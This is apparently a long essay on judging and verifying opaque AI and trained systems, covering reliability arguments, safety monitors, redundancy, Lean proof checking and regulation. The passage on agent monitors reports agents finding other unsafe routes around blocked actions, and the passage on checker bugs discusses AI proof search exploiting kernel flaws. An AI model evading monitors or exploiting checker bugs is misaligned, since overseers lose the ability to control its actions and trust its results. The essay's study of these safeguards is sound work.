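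Ortmann's reply is persuasive, but a system that is reliable for one use may not be reliable for another. In 2022, Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters gave AlphaFold2 sequences with single mutations known to disrupt a protein's fold, and it still predicted something close to the normal shape. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter found that for proteins that switch between two shapes, it usually predicted only one. A biologist who studies disease-causing mutations could easily take the CASP results as support for a use that CASP did not cover. The public database of AlphaFold2's predictions carries a warning that nobody has validated the system for the effects of mutations. Testers found these limits without examining the system's internal workings, as computational reliabilism suggests they could, but they had to test each kind of case separately.

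### When the output concerns a person

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify a belief but deny that it can justify a decision that seriously affects someone. COMPAS, a program used in American courts and prisons, scores how likely a person is to offend again. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people with a certain score are arrested again. The score may be accurate for the group without giving any reason to think that a particular prisoner is one of the 60. Smart and colleagues argue that the prisoner must be able to challenge the decision with new information, and that a human being must answer for it.

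NarxCare, which scores American patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman called Kathryn because prescription records listed her pets' medicines under her name. She needed to find out that those prescriptions had counted against her and to reach someone with the power to disregard them. Proof that the program was right about 99 patients in 100 would not have helped her do either.

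This requires less than full transparency. A clinic could show Kathryn the records and have a doctor make a new decision, even if the program stayed opaque. A formula anyone can read offers no protection if nobody will hear an appeal. So the objection shows that a decision needs more than reliability, but it doesn't refute the claim about belief. Durán and Jongsma make the same distinction. If an algorithm correctly warns that a premature baby is at risk of a dangerous infection, some doctors will give antibiotics at once and others will wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and both groups can say they are putting safety first.

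### Who judges, and how much is at stake

Whether a system is reliable enough also depends on who uses it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, discuss a robot that maps radiation for police officers searching a suspected bomb laboratory. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects. An officer who knows this will not assume that a clear map means an uncontaminated room, but an untrained officer might. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that an assessor has to judge the officer and the robot together.

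They also argue that the required success rate rises with the harm an error could do. Suppose acting on a wrong reading is 100 times as bad as having to check a reading twice. Relying on the robot is then worthwhile if fewer than 1 in 100 readings are wrong. If acting on a wrong reading is 100,000 times as bad, the limit is 1 in 100,000, and the number of failure-free tests needed to support it rises from about 300 to about 300,000.

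Few police officers could make such an assessment. Schmidt and Blatt would give the job to certifiers, independent bodies that examine the system and the training of its users. Their certificates are expert judgements, not mathematical proofs. A certifier would need a "construction model" that lists the main design choices, the components and how they interact, and the problems the developers foresee. A certifier who knows nothing about how a system works has little idea which errors to look for. This requirement brings back some of the need for transparency that computational reliabilism was meant to avoid.

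### Two bridges

Suppose two bridges, each spanning 20 metres, have carried the same traffic for 20 years without trouble. Engineers designed one using calculations. Builders copied the other from the drawings of an oracle that has never been wrong and never explains itself. The heaviest lorries so far weighed 40 tonnes. The two crews have about equally good grounds for letting another 40-tonne lorry cross, and computational reliabilism explains why. But a 60-tonne lorry would be heavier than anything either bridge has carried, so the record alone wouldn't show whether it could cross safely.

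The crew of the calculated bridge gets out the drawings. The bridge's own weight causes a bending moment of 2,500 kNm in the middle, a 40-tonne lorry standing there adds 2,000, and the bridge can resist 6,300. With the Eurocode's usual partial factor for bridges, 1.35 on both loads, the old traffic required

1.35 × (2,500 + 2,000) = 6,075 kNm

and passed. The new lorry adds 3,000 kNm instead of 2,000, which brings the requirement to 7,425, so the crew turns it away. They also know that the bridge would probably have held, but with 15 per cent to spare instead of 40. And they can suggest a remedy. If the same 60 tonnes were spread evenly along 12 metres of the span, the load would add only 2,100 kNm. The requirement would then be 6,210, and the lorry could cross once the crew had checked the other limit states. Nobody has to ask whether the lorry's colour matters.

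The crew of the copied bridge knows that 40-tonne lorries have crossed safely. They can ask the oracle about the bridge, and its record gives them some reason to believe the answer, but they cannot tell whether the question resembles those it has answered before. They could instead send a 45-tonne lorry across, then a 50-tonne one, and measure the sag each time. That plan is reasonable, but it depends on a small piece of theory, that heavier lorries are harder on a bridge. Developers of image networks often have no equivalent of weight, so they do not know which new inputs will be harder for the network.

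The calculation could still be wrong, as it was at Tacoma Narrows, and the crew has to redo it when the load changes. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 flew with guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, and a value that depended on this speed exceeded 32,767, the largest number the software could store for it. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and broke up. People had written the software and could read it, and investigators found the fault within weeks, but nobody had checked the limit against the new flight path before the launch.

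## Building a verifiable system around an unverified part

A fuse melts when the current passes a limit, whatever the cause, so an electrician can protect a house from a faulty toaster without knowing how toasters work. Engineers can similarly leave a trained network unverified and verify the parts around it. This works only if those parts can do their job without relying on the network.

### A simple controller that can take over

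In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a general design of this kind, called Simplex. A complex controller runs the machine in normal use. It performs well, but nobody can verify it. A monitor switches control to a simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state it could not recover from.

Suppose a network drives a warehouse robot at 2 metres a second. The robot can gain at most 1 metre a second of speed every second, and its brakes can remove 2. Ten times a second, a monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. Each time, it allows for the worst thing the network could do before the next measurement, which is to accelerate straight at the obstacle. In that tenth of a second, the robot would cover 0.205 metres and reach 2.1 metres a second. Braking from that speed takes 2.1² / (2 × 2) = 1.10 metres, so the robot needs

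0.205 + 1.10 ≈ 1.31 metres

If the obstacle is farther away than this, the network keeps control until the next measurement; otherwise, the monitor applies the brakes. The same calculation works at any speed. If the robot starts with enough room to stop, it will have enough room at every later measurement, because either there was space for the network's worst action or the robot is already braking. This proves that the robot will not hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the network has learned.

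The proof depends on the brakes and the distance sensor. If a wet floor halves the braking, a robot that starts to brake at 1.3 metres will hit the obstacle at about 1.2 metres a second. The proof also leaves out people who step in front of the robot. But engineers know they need to measure the brakes on wet floors, and they are able to do so.

American F-16 fighters have had a similar system since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map, and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system overrides a pilot instead of a network, but a pilot's reliability can't be verified by calculation either.

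The design needs an action that is both safe and simple. A robot can stop and an aircraft can climb, but a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash. Safe actions are even harder to find for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using other software. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and restricting what agents do. In one, a monitor reduced a household agent's unsafe actions by 65 per cent. In another, 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions were blocked, but the agents found other unsafe routes and, in most settings, completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. The reviewers rate most of the evidence in this field as very uncertain.

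### Redundancy

Engineers also protect a system by duplicating its parts, which works best if the copies fail independently. The separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested did not fail independently, and neither do networks trained on similar data.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks, each of which was wrong on about 24 per cent of the standard test images. If their errors were independent, two networks would both be wrong on 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6 per cent. But two networks typically gave different labels for only 16 per cent of the images, so exactly one of them was wrong on at most 16 per cent. Their error rates add up to 48 per cent, which counts each shared error twice. Subtracting the images that only one got wrong leaves at least 32 per cent, and halving that shows that both were wrong on at least 16 per cent of the images. A second network therefore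 offers much less protection than it would if the errors were independent. Some of the shared errors may be due to ambiguous pictures or incorrect test labels, on which any number of networks would fail together.

These networks had the same design and training data. Using different data or designs does not fully prevent shared errors. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fooled another trained on a separate part of the data. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

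Parts that work on different physical principles make better backups. Radar does not need daylight, so it is unlikely to fail at night for the same reason as a camera. But a typical driverless car uses software to combine the results from all its sensors, and the National Academies note that this software may also be a trained system. An error in that software affects every sensor's contribution.

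### Keeping to known conditions

A third kind of protection is to use the system only where there is evidence that it works. The makers of a self-driving car might limit it to freeways in daylight and good weather. The car then has to detect when those conditions no longer hold. Satellite positioning can show whether it is on a freeway, but detecting fog probably takes a camera and a trained network, which will also make mistakes.

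Suppose a car spends 1 per cent of its time outside the permitted conditions, and a detector correctly classifies 99 per cent of minutes both inside and outside them. In 10,000 minutes, the detector flags 99 of the 100 minutes outside. It also raises 99 false alarms in the other 9,900 minutes, so half of its alarms are false. Making the detector more sensitive would catch more of the minutes outside but interrupt more ordinary trips.

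Unfamiliar things also turn up within the permitted conditions. Developers can add a novelty detector, which compares the network's internal values for a new object with those for known objects. According to the National Academies, such detectors miss some novelties because a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. For example, a network that had learned to tell cars from lorries by size alone would represent a burning car like any other car. Developers can train the network on more varied data, but they cannot test beforehand whether the novelties they anticipated resemble the ones the system will encounter.

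### Where the usual safety process breaks down

These protections are part of a longer process that engineers already use for dangerous machines. Before they write the specification, they list the hazards, estimate how likely and serious each is, and choose safeguards. After the tests, they monitor the system in use. The National Academies examined how trained components affect this process.

The requirements change most, because a trained component's only specification is its examples. The committee therefore recommends dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto a freeway. Engineers would set the accuracy required in each scenario according to the harm an error could do, and collect enough data to reach it. A separate team would collect its own test data, so that the tests are less likely to repeat the developers'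 oversights. Like testing each subgroup of patients separately, dividing the conditions into scenarios depends on somebody thinking of the right groups.

The rest of the system also has to expect errors, whereas traditional safety engineering tries to remove uncertainty. If a car's camera cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down, move closer and look again. To do this well, the car needs probabilities that match how often things happen. If a component lists the places a pedestrian may go next and gives a 99 per cent chance that the list is complete, the pedestrian should go somewhere else only once in 100 times. Developers can check this on test data, but the probabilities may be wrong once conditions change.

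The committee concludes that current trained components do not meet safety-critical standards, because they do not account for rare events and no one can guarantee that they will perform consistently across all their operating conditions. It still considers them usable in a larger design if engineers allow for their errors elsewhere in it.

### Checking the answer instead of its source

Sometimes people can check a system's answer without knowing anything about the system. If a network outputs 83 × 97 as the factorization of 8,051, one multiplication shows whether it is right. Finding the two factors is harder than checking them, and the check is the same whether they came from a network, a mathematician or a guess.

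Mathematicians can check proofs in the same way if every step is explicit. Here is a proof that any whole number divisible by 4 is even:

1. n = 4 × k, for some whole number k (assumption)
2. 4 × k = 2 × (2 × k) (arithmetic)
3. n = 2 × (2 × k) (from lines 1 and 2)
4. n is even (definition of "even", since 2 × k is a whole number)

A proof checker is a program that has a short list of rules and checks each line of a proof against the rule it cites. If line 3 read "n = 2 × (3 × k)", the checker would reject the proof, because that does not follow from lines 1 and 2. The check does not depend on why anyone thought of writing 4 as 2 × 2. If each step is valid, the whole proof is valid, however long it is. Proofs therefore have the compositionality that Boiten says neural networks lack.

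Until recently, it took people too long to write proofs in such detail. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the work of writing such a proof for the Kepler conjecture, which is about stacking spheres, at about 20 person-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had taken 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

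### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. AI produced the proof with his guidance, in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

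They had first confirmed that the statement was the right one. It comes from Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that experts maintain, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Dozens of people then converted the code into its most basic steps and got identical files. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly the one in Mathlib.

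Finally, several proof checkers verified every step. They worked on a file that contained only the steps and no executable code, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the file's size as about 62 gigabytes. One checker accepted it in 28 minutes on a large computer, and another in just over three minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the possibility that the result was itself added as an assumption.

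Nobody had to understand the AI system that found the proof, or even the proof itself. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to spend time explaining the proof's new ideas. Those ideas, which no checker can supply, may matter more to mathematics than knowing that the hypothesis is true.

### Faults in the checkers

People still have to trust the checker. Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel approves it, so a fault in the kernel can let a false theorem through, though a fault elsewhere in Lean's software should not.

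In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the proof even though it was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

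A separately written checker, nanoda, had also accepted the false proof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares using a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either when the first one breaks down. Paulson knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Kumar had used a week-old version of nanoda.

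Two checkers are better than one, but the usual calculation for redundancy assumes that failures coincide only by chance, and an AI system searching for a proof might find an invalid one that both checkers accept. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. But AI had become very good at finding such bugs, so Breitner set out to build a checker with a proof of its own correctness.

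The result is called con-leche. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche's method can never accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory contains no contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists what remains to be trusted. Lean's original kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let an error through. The software that turns con-leche into machine instructions could also have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same method. An error in the Lean software is unlikely to occur in the Rust software too.

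Con-leche is a strong example of AI-written software with a proof. It is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. It accepted the Riemann proof a few weeks after its release, but only after the developers extended it to handle one type of definition the proof used.

### Faults in the statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but the statement may not mean what people think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the two-line version as a meaningful statement and would reject only an attempted proof of it.

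Anyone who knows Lean could spot that mistake. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is also short, and Mathlib already had the definitions it needs. Other statements are much harder to read. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure. To confirm what it proves, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reported that its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

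That October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw checked code alongside a paper could easily have assumed it did.

The written argument may also differ from the checked one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and finds that the two do not correspond. The paper also argues that no program can translate ordinary mathematical language faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, and many theorems are easy to translate. When the two versions do not match, the Lean proof is no evidence for the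 written argument, though the mismatch does not make the checked theorem false.

### Which answers people can check

Checking works best when people can state exactly what counts as a correct answer.

| Task | What a check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Every step follows from the rules | Whether the statement means what people intend |
| Writing a program to an exact specification | The program meets it for every permitted input | Whether the specification is right |
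| Designing a beam | The resistance exceeds the effect of the loads | Hazards that the engineer left out |
| Solving an equation by trial | Each proposed solution works | Whether there are other solutions |
| Diagnosing a disease from a scan | Little without further tests or time | Whether this patient has the disease |
| Recognising a pedestrian | Little before the car has to act | Whether a person is there |

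Engineers could still verify a bridge designed by an opaque network by applying the same limit states and partial factors as they would to any other design. They would also need to check anything the calculation omits, such as whether an unusual shape responds badly to wind.

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, similarly distinguishes tasks with exact rules from questions about the open world, such as diagnosis and fact-checking. For open-world questions, a checker can at best compare particular answers with independent evidence. Yin warns against using another language model as that evidence, since its mistakes may have the same causes. The similar errors that Kim and colleagues found support this warning.

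Most software falls between these extremes. It could have an exact specification, but usually nobody has written one. Suppose a program has to sort every third number in a list, starting with the first, and leave the others alone. Given 9, 4, 6, 2, it should return 2, 4, 6, 9. A careless specification might require only that every third number be in ascending order and that the others stay the same. A program that returned 0, 4, 6, 0 would meet this specification, and a proof that it did would be valid. The specification also has to state that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

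Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six language models to write specifications for 164 small programming problems, including this one. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted a large set of correct results but could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model wrote passing specifications for 28 per cent of the problems, and the worst for 1 per cent.

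These scores understate how well the models write specifications, because even a perfect specification would often have failed. When Yang and colleagues used specifications written by experts, the best model could complete the proofs about correct results for only 30 per cent of the problems. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has since become far better at proofs. The test remains useful because it checks whether a specification permits too much, which an ordinary proof about a program would not reveal.

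Requirements for agents have the same problem. A monitor can work correctly and still enforce the wrong rule if the requirement was mistranslated. In a study that Dantas and colleagues review, language models translated instructions into a formal planning language, and only 25 to 34 per cent of the translations kept the intended meaning.

### What certifiers require

Regulators and standards bodies mostly ask developers for a documented argument instead of a proof. A *safety case* states a claim, such as "the car gives way to pedestrians at crossings", breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence such as test results. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example. A safety case can combine everything described above, including a verified brake, tests of a network and limits on where the car may drive.

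The quality of a safety case depends on how thoroughly people look for reasons it might be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Its safety case had missed the danger. An official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades.

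For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in 2024 on systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers have to define the operating conditions, show that the training data cover them, and show that the network performs as required on new data. The guidance excludes systems that act without human oversight or continue to learn in flight. In November 2025, the agency proposed formal specifications based on this work.

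ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI to the existing safety standards for road vehicles. Manufacturers derive requirements for the trained component from those for the whole vehicle, manage the data throughout its life, build a safety argument and monitor the vehicle after release. Neither document provides a calculation like the one for β that would turn measurements of a network into a probability of failure.

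The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the intended use. Developers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for which the Act sets no figure, and state that level in the instructions. They must also make the system resistant to errors, for example with backups or fail-safe plans. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to the laws for those industries.

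These duties do not apply yet. Samsami's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as managing workers, and to August 2028 for systems covered by existing product-safety laws.

### Software that inspects bridges

The third annex also covers software used as a safety component in managing and operating critical infrastructure, but only digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not mention bridges, tunnels or inspection. Samsami concludes that software which judges the condition of a bridge is not in the high-risk class. The class does include software that assigns work to the bridge's repair crew according to their past behaviour. The duties are not yet in force, so courts have not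 had a chance to test this reading.

In the United States, federal rules require a qualified team leader to be on site and take an active part throughout a bridge inspection. Samsami searched the rules and found no mention of artificial intelligence or drones. The software is therefore unregulated, but a person remains responsible for the result.

Both systems of law rely heavily on people to catch the software's mistakes. Samsami cites four decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which gets stronger when checking takes effort. If software marks possible cracks in 2,000 photographs a day and one inspector reviews them all in eight hours, each photograph gets about 14 seconds. Samsami argues that anyone who relies on human review should have to state such a figure, so an auditor can judge whether the review is realistic.

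Time alone may not be enough, because the model law for American engineers requires the person in charge to be able to answer questions about the decisions made. An engineer can explain why a beam needs to resist 162 kNm. An engineer who has accepted a network's rating of a cracked girder can describe the network's test record, but would have to examine the girder to explain the rating itself.
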